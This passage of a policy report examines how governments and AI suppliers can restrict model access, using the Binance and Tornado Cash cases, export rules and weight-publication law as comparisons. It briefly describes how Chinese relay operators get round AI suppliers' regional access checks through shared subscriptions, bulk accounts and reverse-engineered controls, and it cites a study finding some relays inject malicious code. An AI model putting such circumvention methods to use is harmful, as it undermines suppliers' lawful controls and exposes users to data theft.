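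Other Americans traded without opening a Binance account. Binance let some brokers create unlimited sub-accounts for their clients, whom it didn't require to register. It had almost no location controls on these brokers until late 2021, and it didn't start examining their identity checks until 2022. This arrangement closely resembles an AI relay, since one account holder stands between the platform and many people it can't identify. But Binance recruited these brokers, whereas Anthropic bans relays when it finds them. One Binance employee's targets included signing up at least 30 more brokers by the end of the year.

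Binance also hid its American users in its own records. In late 2020 a senior manager told the employee in charge of the customer database to replace the country code "U.S." with "UNKWN". The next monthly report no longer listed the United States, and it listed roughly the same share of users as unknown as it had previously listed as American.

Investigators could tell from Binance's messages that the leaks were deliberate. The chief compliance officer wrote in February 2020 that "on the surface we cannot be seen to have US users", and recommended getting them by "other creative means". Binance has admitted the facts in its plea agreement but neither admits nor denies the rest of FinCEN's findings. But the Justice Department's account, which rests on Binance's admissions, also describes executives planning to move VIP customers to offshore accounts.

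### What the guilty pleas cost and changed

On 21 November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act (the main American law against money laundering), failing to register as a money transmitter, and violating sanctions law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. The sanctions offence arose because the exchange's software matched buyers with sellers automatically, so admitting both Americans and Iranians meant that they would trade with each other. The department put these trades at over $898 million between January 2018 and May 2022.

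Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, and resigned as chief executive. His plea agreement recommended a fine of $50 million, according to the U.S. *Government's Motion on Proposed Plea Proceedings* (2023).

Binance agreed to pay the Justice Department $4.32 billion, of which $2.51 billion was forfeited money and $1.81 billion was a fine. FinCEN announced a penalty of $3.4 billion, though its order called for a payment of $780 million. The Treasury's sanctions office announced a penalty of $968 million. The three agencies' figures overlap because the Justice Department credited about $1.8 billion towards Binance's settlements with other agencies.

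The Justice Department put Binance's profit from American users at over $1.6 billion between August 2017 and October 2022. The $4.32 billion penalty was therefore about 2.7 times the profit. A company that cared only about money, and foresaw both figures, would still have broken the law if it thought its chance of punishment was below

1.6 ÷ 4.32 ≈ 37%.

The true break-even chance of punishment is probably higher, because American traders also helped Binance attract customers elsewhere. Large trading firms are always ready to buy and sell, which gives other customers better prices. By 2022 Binance handled about 60% of spot trading on centralised exchanges. If American customers had helped it earn another $1 billion in profit from the rest of the world, the break-even chance would have been 60%. Even a very large fine can therefore be a weak deterrent if executives doubt that it will be imposed.

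The settlements also required Binance to accept independent monitors, one for three years under the Justice Department and one for five years under FinCEN. The Treasury would keep access to Binance's books, records and systems through its monitor, according to the IRS, and Binance could face a suspended penalty of $150 million if it broke the terms.

FinCEN's instructions for a review of Binance's controls targeted the specific ways the company had evaded its own rules. The reviewers had to examine whether Binance had identified the people who could trade or move money through sub-accounts, and whether the chief executive's office or the VIP team could overrule compliance staff who wanted to remove a customer. A regulator that only counted blocked accounts would have missed both problems.

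FinCEN required Binance to leave the United States completely. Binance removed Customer A as part of its settlement, nearly six years after identifying it as American. It had removed another large American trading firm in late 2022, while still under investigation. These departures are good evidence that the case changed access for firms the geoblock had never affected. They reveal little about Americans with small accounts and VPNs. Because the reviewers report to FinCEN, outsiders have no easy way to check how many of them remain on the platform.

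The monitors and penalties have not ended doubts about Binance's compliance. FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in October 2026 the Justice Department was reviewing whether the company had kept to the 2023 settlement and whether it had broken sanctions on Iran. A month earlier, federal prosecutors in Manhattan had applied to seize from Binance $61 million that they described as proceeds of black-market Iranian oil sales. Prosecutors have not accused Binance or its employees of wrongdoing in this investigation, which may end without charges. Binance says it keeps strengthening its controls and will cooperate.

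A settlement also depends on whether later officials want to enforce it. Senate Democrats led by Adam Schiff have pressed the Treasury and the Justice Department for updates on their oversight of Binance. They cited reports of Iranian sanctions evasion and of ties between the exchange and members of the Trump administration, according to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*. The October review suggests enforcement has continued. But officials' power to reopen a settlement deters a company only if the company expects them to use it. An executive who expects a change of government to bring leniency has a reason to delay compliance.

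### What Binance learned from BitMEX

In October 2020, the CFTC, which regulates derivatives, charged another exchange, BitMEX, with running an unregistered trading platform and breaking rules, including those against money laundering. BitMEX settled with the CFTC and FinCEN in August 2021. FinCEN's part of the settlement covered failures to identify customers, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions. Binance was doing much the same things, so the charges should have deterred it.

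The BitMEX case had a slight effect on Binance. That same October, a Binance employee asked the chief compliance officer to exempt Customer A from the usual questions about American ties. He replied that "the Bitmex incident has made management more cautious", asked whether the business team still wanted to go ahead, and said he would make an exception if it did. He approved it the same day.

This is only one especially valuable customer, but the wider pattern is not much better. Americans' trading volume on Binance kept rising until 2021, and Binance estimated that American firms traded more than $35 billion on the platform in a single month late that year. Binance introduced identity checks for all users in the month that BitMEX settled. The settlement may have contributed to that decision, but by then American authorities had also been asking Binance about its own conduct for years.

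Suing one operator therefore seems to have made its largest competitor more careful about appearances before it changed the competitor's behaviour. That is a modest result for a strategy that relies on making an example of one company. It also suggests that regulators should look at a company's biggest customers first, since the company may be willing to block the small ones.

### Why prosecutors could reach Binance

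Binance operated offshore but was within American reach. It employed more than 100 people in the United States, including senior executives. It worked with an American financial institution to offer a dollar stablecoin, which had more than $23 billion in circulation in November 2022. Merit Peak, a trading company that Zhao owned, handled large orders for Binance's customers and did about $1.2 billion of crypto trades with Customer A. Records of some of these trades show dollars passing through Merit Peak's account at an American institution.

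Binance also wanted a lawful place in the American market. Binance.US registered with FinCEN in 2019, although FinCEN concluded that Binance had set it up partly to draw regulators' attention away from the main exchange. Zhao said the work on VIP accounts was meant to limit Binance's losses while making "the US regulatory authorities not trouble us". Unlike an operator that plans to close its site next year and open another, a company that hopes to operate openly for decades eventually has to settle with those authorities.

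The history of online poker supports the same conclusion, since the companies listed in London left the American market while their privately owned competitors stayed.

Garantex was a harder target, and its operators moved to Grinex after the seizures. DeepSeek was also a harder target, as it had no office in the European Union even though it was well known.

### Holding AI suppliers liable

The US government can reach Anthropic, OpenAI and Google more easily than it could reach Binance, because their headquarters, executives and most important assets are in the United States. That is why Anthropic could respond to the June 2026 directive within hours. If the government wants to restrict access to these companies' models, it doesn't need to prosecute anyone to get them to respond.

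Prosecution would matter more if a supplier pretended to exclude customers while helping them stay. Nothing published about Anthropic resembles the Binance messages, and Anthropic has less incentive to keep such customers. Rule-breaking customers of every kind provided an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue, whereas Binance at times got 15% to 20% of its transaction fees from American VIP customers alone. But 5% to 7% is a lot of money, and a company with fewer lawful customers could be more tempted to keep the rule-breaking ones.

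The cloud companies that sell AI models deserve more scrutiny. Leiphone (雷峰网) reported that their sales staff in China sought help abroad to open overseas accounts. If that is true, those staff were in a similar position to Binance's VIP team, although the report does not establish that senior managers approved. A rule modelled on the Binance settlement would stop sales staff from overruling the people who check customers, and would let an inspector read the messages between them.

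Such a rule could also make suppliers check who their resellers' customers are. FinCEN wanted Binance to identify everyone who could move money or trade through a sub-account. The equivalent for AI would be to identify everyone who can send prompts through a reseller's account, which would be far more intrusive. If a company used an API to build a homework app with two million users, all of those children and parents would have to show identity documents so that the supplier could find a few relays.

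A narrower duty could cover only resellers and unusually heavy users. It would spare the homework app's users, but it might not keep out every laboratory, because a determined one could spread its requests over thousands of accounts, as Alibaba allegedly did. The narrower duty still seems better, because suppliers would have less excuse for ignoring large resellers, and ordinary users would not have to prove their identity to use AI.

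Prosecutors would also need an offence to charge. Binance broke clear legal duties to register, check customers and obey sanctions, but an AI supplier that serves a Chinese customer in breach of its own terms has not necessarily broken any law. Binance's guilty plea is therefore an argument for defining AI suppliers' legal duties before relying on prosecution.

Liability is least useful against the relays themselves. A relay operator told China Newsweek (2026), in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？*, that 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (about $290 to $710) is enough to open one. The magazine also describes a factory worker who set up a relay by following online tutorials and was soon taking in roughly 1,000 to 10,000 yuan a day in customer deposits. Most such operators have no American staff, no need for an American licence and little property that an American court could seize, but Chinese police can reach them directly.

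### China's own action against relays

Chinese police have acted against at least one relay operator, according to his own statement. In May 2026, a man in Shanghai who used the online name Guapi announced that he was closing his relay. He wrote that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models through APIs, and that he was now on bail and expected a conviction. He said he could not refund customers' deposits because he had handed over his proceeds and would have to pay a fine.

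On 8 June, the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence and counter-espionage agency, published a warning on its WeChat account. China's Ministry of State Security (2026), in *“AI中转站”风险不容小觑*, gave four reasons for concern:

- some relays keep users' data without proper encryption, or sell it to companies that train models;
- some replace an expensive model with a cheaper one;
- some plant malicious code that steals passwords or takes control of a computer;
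- some send users' data abroad without the security assessment that Chinese law requires.

The ministry advised people to choose authorised platforms, remove sensitive details before sending a prompt, and change their access keys regularly, but it did not tell them to stop using relays. It listed low prices, convenient payment and the ability to get around foreign suppliers' restrictions among the reasons relays are popular. Jiang (2026) noted in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that the ministry recognised both legitimate and unreliable operators.

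The ministry's stated concern was the safety of Chinese data, including state secrets, and nothing in its warning suggests that China was trying to enforce Anthropic's regional ban. The third danger it named is real, though perhaps uncommon. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and colleagues tested more than 400 relays and found that nine, or about 2%, inserted malicious code, according to China Newsweek. A programmer who lets an AI agent run commands automatically could lose a great deal by using one of them.

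Commercial interests may also play a part. A week after the warning, *如何甄别靠谱的“AI中转站”* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) advised readers to use the platforms of state-owned companies and large cloud providers. Its expert worked for China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company, and recommended his employer's platform, which offers more than 300 Chinese and foreign models. Moving customers from anonymous relays to such platforms would protect their data and bring business to China Mobile and its competitors.

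The Claude and GPT models, however, have no authorised platform in mainland China. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told China Newsweek that resellers currently have no fully lawful way to offer foreign models to Chinese customers, no matter how they package them. If China enforced its rules thoroughly, it would therefore block much of the access that Anthropic is trying to prevent. Instead, it warns users and punishes particular operators, which leaves most of the trade in place.

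Shao also explained how prosecutors might charge an operator. A foreign supplier's checks on devices, internet addresses and access keys count as technical protection, and Chinese criminal law may treat reverse-engineering a way past them as intruding into a computer system or supplying tools for doing so. An operator with more than 10,000 users and monthly sales of 500,000 yuan (about $71,000) could face three to seven years in prison. Chinese law could therefore protect the controls Anthropic uses to exclude Chinese customers.

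Operators disagree about what is illegal. Mo Li (a pseudonym), the operator who estimated the start-up costs, built software that divides one account among up to several dozen people a day. He thought this was legal, and contrasted it with using stolen credit cards or registering accounts in bulk. Anthropic would ban both kinds of relay. If the police pursue only the second kind, they may remove the cheapest sellers, some of whom charge as little as 3% of the official price. Relays that share ordinary subscriptions could still sell access at around 10% of that price.

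The arrest and the warning had some effect. Tang Ke, another operator who spoke under a pseudonym, saw competitors hurriedly close relays they had run for months. His supplier began to demand an internet content licence from anyone who wanted to resell access. The licence requires a registered company with at least one million yuan in capital, 200 to 500 times what Mo Li thought it cost to open a relay. Tang was building a new platform with officially authorised models and expected to charge more. An operator based abroad was moving into tools for making videos and images.

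These accounts come from a few people in a large trade, some of whom had reasons to present themselves as reformed. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) described the ministry's warning as a sign that Beijing was extending its attention from AI developers to intermediaries. The official enforcement figures do not yet show this. By early September, China's internet regulator had taken action against more than 2,400 websites and apps in a campaign against the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The announced targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children. They did not include relays, so the 2,400 figure should not be read as a count of closed relays.

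Three months after the warning, a Team Cymru scan reported by Markovic still found thousands of relays. Nobody had published a comparable scan from the spring, so the number might have been higher before the arrest. But if the Chinese government intended to end the trade, it was still far from doing so.

Even a much harsher campaign might leave the largest users alone. The police can frighten a student who runs a relay, and his customers may switch to a Chinese model rather than risk losing another deposit. But ByteDance's engineers could keep using personal subscriptions, and a laboratory could still open accounts through companies abroad. The Chinese government has much more reason to protect its citizens from malicious relays than to stop its AI companies from learning what they can from Claude.

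## Can software or model weights be restricted after publication?

Prosecutors could make Binance remove customers because it ran the exchange. The developers of Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of crypto payments, gave up control of its main components in 2020, so they could not have removed anyone even under a court order. After the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, its use fell by about 70%, but the program kept running. Published model weights raise a similar problem, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

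### How Tornado Cash works

Payments on Ethereum, the network where people mostly use Tornado Cash, are public. Anyone who knows a person's Ethereum address can see what that person receives and spends there. Tornado Cash lets a user move money between two addresses without revealing the connection between them. The user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret key. The user can later use the key to withdraw the same amount to a new address. If 1,000 people have each put 1 ether into the pool, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing whose deposit a withdrawal came from.

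Each pool is a smart contract, a program stored on the network that runs automatically when somebody sends it a request. The developers could originally alter the pools. According to *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), an appeals court ruling on the sanctions, a 2020 ceremony with more than 1,100 participants permanently removed this ability from at least 20 contracts. The developers could still change some optional features and the website that made the pools easy to use.

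People had lawful reasons to use Tornado Cash. One of the users who challenged the sanctions had donated to Ukraine and feared that Russian hackers would trace the payment to him. But the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, also used the program to launder stolen crypto.

### What the sanctions did to its use

The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its main sanctions list on 8 August 2022, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. That figure probably counts nearly all the money that had passed through Tornado Cash, since a Dutch court later put the criminal money at about $2.2 billion.

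*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study, used Ethereum's public records to compare activity before and after the announcement. Average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72%. Use stayed low until the data ended in December 2023.

The pools worked as before, but the main Tornado Cash websites went offline and some crypto exchanges began to block payments involving its addresses. A determined user could still send requests directly to the pools, but most people evidently did not bother or did not want the legal risk.

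The study lacks an unaffected comparison group, and crypto trading fell generally in 2022, so the sanctions may not explain the whole 72% drop. But the price of Tornado Cash's token fell by 60% within days of the announcement, which suggests that the sanctions explain much of it. The researchers also could not see where users lived. The sanctions mainly bound Americans, so even perfect compliance would have left some foreign use.

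Pool balances recovered better than the number of transactions. After an initial rush of withdrawals, balances gradually rose again, and the average after the sanctions was higher than before in every pool except the largest, which takes deposits of 100 ether. This comparison probably overstates the recovery, since the earlier average may include months when the pools were new and nearly empty. The number of new depositing addresses also stayed low, and a pool gives less privacy if the same few people make most of the deposits.

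By making the largest pool less busy, the sanctions may have made it harder to launder the proceeds of a big theft quickly, though the study did not measure this. A thief with 10,000 stolen ether needs 100 deposits to put it through that pool, but 10,000 to put it through the 1-ether pool.

Brownworth and colleagues also examined builders, the companies that assemble Ethereum transactions into the blocks that make up the public record. Twelve builders produced about 79% of blocks. If all twelve had refused Tornado Cash transactions, the program would have become much slower to use. Instead, the share of blocks containing such transactions generally rose after the sanctions announcement. Some large builders began refusing them after a district court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, and two builders then produced over half of the blocks that still included them.

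So a program that nobody could switch off still depended on a few companies. Downloaded model weights don't depend even on these, because they run without a network.

### Sanctions on something nobody owns

The Treasury had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Six users sued, lost in the district court, and won on appeal in November 2024.

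The appeals court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally exclude others from it. Nobody had been able to exclude anyone from the pools since the ceremony in 2020, so the court held that they were not property and that the Treasury had no power under the Act to block them. The court also rejected the Treasury's argument that Tornado Cash profited from the pools much as an inventor profits from a patent. It found that the fees came from optional contracts that people could still change, and that the Treasury had not shown that Tornado Cash itself received any of them.

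The court also observed that the sanctions did not prevent North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. It called the Treasury's concerns legitimate and suggested that Congress might update the 1977 Act.

The Fifth Circuit's Tornado Cash ruling covers only software that no one can control. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many other crypto projects keep some control over their software. The Treasury may still be able to sanction those projects.

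The U.S. Department of the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. It did not say that it accepted the appeals court's reasoning. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* quotes it as citing "novel legal and policy issues". Roman Semenov, one of the three founders, stayed on the list, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

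AI developers could not easily use this ruling to protect their weights from sanctions. Most publish weights under a licence, and a company that claims the right to set conditions on a file would struggle to argue that nobody owns it. A better defence might be the exemption for "informational materials" that Legion LegalTech raised in its lawsuit over Fable 5.

### Writing code and running a service

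Sanctions targeted the software, while prosecutors in the Netherlands and the United States pursued its developers. Alexey Pertsev, another founder, told a Dutch court that Tornado Cash's design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The court replied that he had chosen that design and should have built in a way to act against abuse if he had wanted one. It convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, according to the District Court of Oost-Brabant's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024).

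The developers' decision to give up control had opposite legal effects in the two countries. In the American sanctions case, it put the pools beyond the Treasury's powers, but in the Dutch criminal case, it counted against Pertsev. The rulings do not contradict each other, because the American court interpreted the word "property" while the Dutch court considered what Pertsev knew and did. But a developer who reads only the American ruling could conclude that giving up control is safe, which could be a serious mistake in the Netherlands.

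Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, objects that the court treated neutral code as a criminal. At an event described in DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, she argued that nobody prosecutes a carmaker when robbers escape in its car, and asked whether a person who can't change the code should be responsible forever for what others do with it. The carmaker comparison fits Pertsev less well than it would fit someone who published a program and moved on, because the court found that he discussed thefts in chat groups and kept improving the program until his arrest in August 2022. Her point about permanent responsibility is harder to dismiss, although the court's account of his conduct ends with the arrest.

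Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. As of that event in 2026, the appeal still had no hearing date, and the moderator hoped for one in 2027.

American prosecutors presented the third founder, Roman Storm, as running a business. They told the jury that he and his partners paid for essential infrastructure, advertised the service and took more than $12 million in profit, according to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025). They also said he kept the service going after the FBI publicly linked a huge theft to North Korea.

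On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025). Prosecutors want to retry him on those charges. The judge has set the retrial for 26 April 2027 but still has to rule on Storm's request for an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

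The case against the founders of Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin app, was more straightforward. Samourai charged fees for coordinating exchanges of bitcoin between users and for adding unnecessary steps to payments to make them harder to trace. More than $2 billion passed through these two services. The authorities traced about $237 million of it, or roughly 12%, to crime.

The founders had also advertised to criminals. William Hill recommended the service on a darknet forum to someone who wanted to "clean dirty BTC", and Keonne Rodriguez described mixing in a private message as "money laundering for bitcoin". In November 2025 a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four, according to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025). They also gave up about $6.4 million, which Samourai had earned in fees, and each had to pay a $250,000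 fine.

| Case | What the defendant ran | Control over customers' payments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Fog | A mixer that held customers' coins | Full | Conviction upheld on appeal |
| Samourai Wallet | Paid services that arranged the mixing | Could shut the services down | Prison terms of five and four years |
| Tornado Cash (Storm) | Website and other infrastructure | None over the pools | One conviction; retrial on two charges set for April 2027 |
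| Tornado Cash (Pertsev) | Continued development of the software | None over the pools | Five years and four months; appeal pending |

(The Bitcoin Fog appeal comes from Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.)

American prosecutors seem most confident when the defendant ran a service, and their stated policy fits this pattern. Two weeks after Storm's conviction, a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that "merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime", according to The Block's *'Writing code without ill intent is not a crime'*. He added that the department would not bring one money-transmission charge over truly decentralised software if no third party controlled users' assets. But he left room for other charges where a developer had criminal intent, as Latham & Watkins' *DOJ Official Addresses DeFi Platform Developer Liability Under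 Money Transmission Statute* (2025) notes. A later administration could change this policy without asking Congress.

By this standard, a laboratory that publishes weights and runs no service afterwards faces little risk of prosecution in the United States. Someone who adapts those weights to write ransomware and sells access by the month is much closer to Samourai's position.

The Dutch reasoning could apply more widely, because under it a developer can be at fault for leaving out controls. But Tornado Cash hid the origin of money every time it worked, and hiding the origin of stolen money is itself the crime of money laundering. A general-purpose language model is used mostly for lawful work, so a Dutch prosecutor would need much more than a missing safeguard to make the same case against its developer.

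Convictions can deter future developers, but they do not remove software that is already public. People kept using the Tornado Cash pools after Pertsev went to prison.

### Are model weights speech?

American developers may have a constitutional defence against restrictions on publication. In the early 1990s the US government regulated strong encryption software as a weapon, so anyone who wanted to post it online needed an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued.

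In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, so the export licensing system restrained speech before publication. The system also gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no prompt review by a court.

*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it recognised that code makes computers do things as well as expressing ideas, which can give the government more reason to regulate it.

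A published AI model usually includes some readable source code that describes its structure, and *Bernstein* supports treating that code as protected speech. The weights are billions of numbers produced by training. No one wrote them individually, and no one can read them as an explanation. They are closer to object code, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly limited its decision to source code.

There are reasonable arguments that weights are speech. Researchers share them so that others can check their results, and some study the numbers to learn how models work. But scientists also learn from virus samples they send each other, and few people would call the samples speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court remarked that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be speech. That is because the novel's author had something to say and encoded it.

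Even if courts decided that the First Amendment covers weights, the government could still restrict them in some circumstances. The *Corley* court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Under this approach, the government must show that a restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

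A rule that applies before release can prevent copies from spreading, but it looks like the licensing system that the *Bernstein* panel rejected. A ban after release avoids that comparison, but if thousands of people abroad already have the file, the ban accomplishes little and the government will struggle to justify the burden on Americans. A licensing rule would have the best chance of surviving a legal challenge if it covered a narrow class of dangerous models, set a deadline for officials to decide, and let developers go to court quickly.

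The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive foreign publications. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the Post Office from delivering communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. If weights are speech, an American ban on downloading Chinese models could face the same objection.

### Copies, gates and regional licences

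In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its LLaMA language model only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone shared the files through a torrent. Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies, but it had no single company to contact about the torrent.

Many developers still use gated downloads. On Hugging Face, a publisher can require people to log in, share contact details and accept a licence, and can approve each request by hand. The gate records who took a copy from the publisher, but it does nothing once one of those people passes the file on. If a developer approves 1,000 people, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

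Some licences exclude whole regions. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it withheld the licence for the image-processing versions from people living in the European Union and companies based there. Meta had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Europeans could still use products that other companies built with these models, so a start-up in Lyon that could not lawfully run the model itself could buy a service from an American company that did.

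That exception makes sense if Meta wanted to limit its own legal exposure in Europe, but not if it wanted to deny Europeans the model's abilities. The Chinese company Tencent has published models under a licence that excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and goes further by forbidding the use of the models' outputs there.

A regional licence mainly constrains organisations that have lawyers. A French bank will probably obey it, because the bank has property that Meta could pursue and customers who might question a breach. A hobbyist in Marseille can download a copy that someone else has uploaded without access checks, and Meta is unlikely to find out. Meta might also struggle in court, because copyright normally protects what people create and it is uncertain whether it covers model weights, which are produced by training.

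Hosting sites are easier to reach than individual users. An American court could order Hugging Face or GitHub to remove a model, and many people would then give up, as many Tornado Cash users seem to have done when its websites disappeared. But unlike Tornado Cash users, who needed access every time, someone who wants weights needs the hosting site only once, so removing a model in its first hours could prevent far more copies than removing it a month later. American officials would also have little influence over ModelScope, the Chinese hosting site that Alibaba set up.

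### American and Chinese export rules

A government has the most control over model weights before their developer publishes them. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule, usually called the diffusion rule, that controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. Companies needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model if training it had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The terms were easier for companies from close allies.

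The Commerce Department argued that exporting advanced models to any country, even an ally, made China more likely to obtain them, according to Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). Yet the rule exempted open weights, which anyone in China could download, and closed models less powerful than the best open one. If a developer anywhere had published a more powerful open model, the exemption would have expanded to cover American closed models below that level.

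There were legal and practical arguments for the exemption. American export law generally doesn't restrict published information, and the free-speech cases made a ban on publication risky. The best open models were also weaker than the best closed ones at the time, so the department could argue that their benefits outweighed the danger. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted export controls to cover open models too.

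Nobody learned whether the weight controls would have worked. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it.

Chinese officials began discussing their own restrictions in 2026. By July they had met domestic AI companies about possible licences for advanced models, perhaps including open ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). By then, the Chinese company Z.ai had a model, GLM 5.2, almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, so China had an advanced capability of its own to protect.

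The draft that China's commerce and science ministries published on 16 October was milder than those talks had suggested. It lists 23 AI technologies, including language models, agents and computing clusters. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, distinguished between using a Chinese model and moving it abroad. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, the draft does not restrict foreigners who use a model through an API, website or app, even if the model is on the list. It does cover transferring the underlying technology or deploying it on servers abroad, but open-source releases would be licensed automatically.

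For example, a bank in Jakarta could keep using a listed model through its Chinese supplier's API. The supplier might need a licence to install the same closed model on the bank's own servers. If the supplier published the weights with an automatic licence, the bank could download and install them itself.

| Rule | Foreigners' use through an API | Export of closed weights | Publication of weights |
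|---|---|---|---|
| American diffusion rule, January 2025 | Not restricted | Licence for the largest models | Exempt |
| American directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Restricted for two models | Also covered for the same models | Not at issue |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Not restricted | Controlled for listed technologies | Automatic licensing |

A supplier earns money from API use and keeps control of the model, but it gives up both advantages when it publishes the weights. The lenient treatment of open releases therefore suggests that the government also values having developers around the world build on Chinese models.

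On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to publish models openly and license them for use abroad. People outside China had already been using DeepSeek's models for well over a year, but the registration requirement means that officials learn about a release and could object. That two companies completed registration in the first week does not show how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous. Licensing is automatic now, but it could become much less so if a Chinese developer wanted to publish a model with exceptional hacking abilities.

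The draft was open for comment until 15 November. Whatever its final form, it can affect only future releases.

### How much hardware does a copy need?

A person with a copy of the weights still needs a computer that can hold them. The memory required, in bytes, is

number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A model with one trillion parameters therefore takes up 500 gigabytes (GB) of memory at 4 bits per parameter and 1,000 GB at 8 bits. Using fewer bits can make the answers worse. The model also needs working memory for the conversation it is processing. The following table adds a rough 20% for this, but long documents or many simultaneous users need more.

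| Bits per parameter | Weights alone | With 20% working memory | Data-centre chips with 80 GB | Gaming cards with 32 GB | Desktop computers with 512 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 GB | 600 GB | 8 | 19 | 2 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 1,200 GB | 15 | 38 | 3 |

Eight data-centre chips fit in one standard server. At an assumed but plausible rent of $3 an hour per chip, a company could run the 4-bit version for $24 an hour. Two of the 512 GB desktop computers that Apple began selling in 2025 could also hold it, but they would answer much more slowly. This hardware is too expensive for most hobbyists, but a laboratory or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford it.

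Smaller models hardly face this barrier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, takes up around 60 GB when stored at 4 bits per parameter, and fits on a single data-centre chip. Restricting hardware would also do little to stop people who use an open model through a hosting company, because they need no special hardware of their own.

Hardware matters much more for serving millions of people or training the next model. A developer that trains a large model on 10,000 chips uses 1,250 times as many as the eight in the table. Officials are much more likely to find a cluster of that size than a single server.

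The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 concerns computing on this larger scale. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American controls had restricted sales of such chips to China for years, but Chinese laboratories could still rent them in other countries. Because the licence applies to the chip, the Commerce Department also appears to avoid having to argue that remote computing is itself an export.

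The rule will probably do little to stop a Chinese company from running weights it already has, since the company could use chips inside China or rent a few from a small provider. It could do more to slow the development of new models. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. But the rule may not cut off all access, because data centres abroad have to find out who their customers really are, and a Chinese laboratory can rent through a foreign company, just as others have opened Claude accounts through one.

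## Where do users go when a lawful supplier is cut off?

When a supplier leaves a market, its customers can keep using it through a VPN or a reseller, switch to another supplier, or go without. The effect of a ban therefore depends heavily on what they can use instead. If the easiest substitute is a supplier that ignores the rules, a ban can leave users less protected than before. Researchers have measured these choices in some detail for pornography sites and licensed betting, but hardly at all for AI.

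### Pornhub's withdrawal from American states

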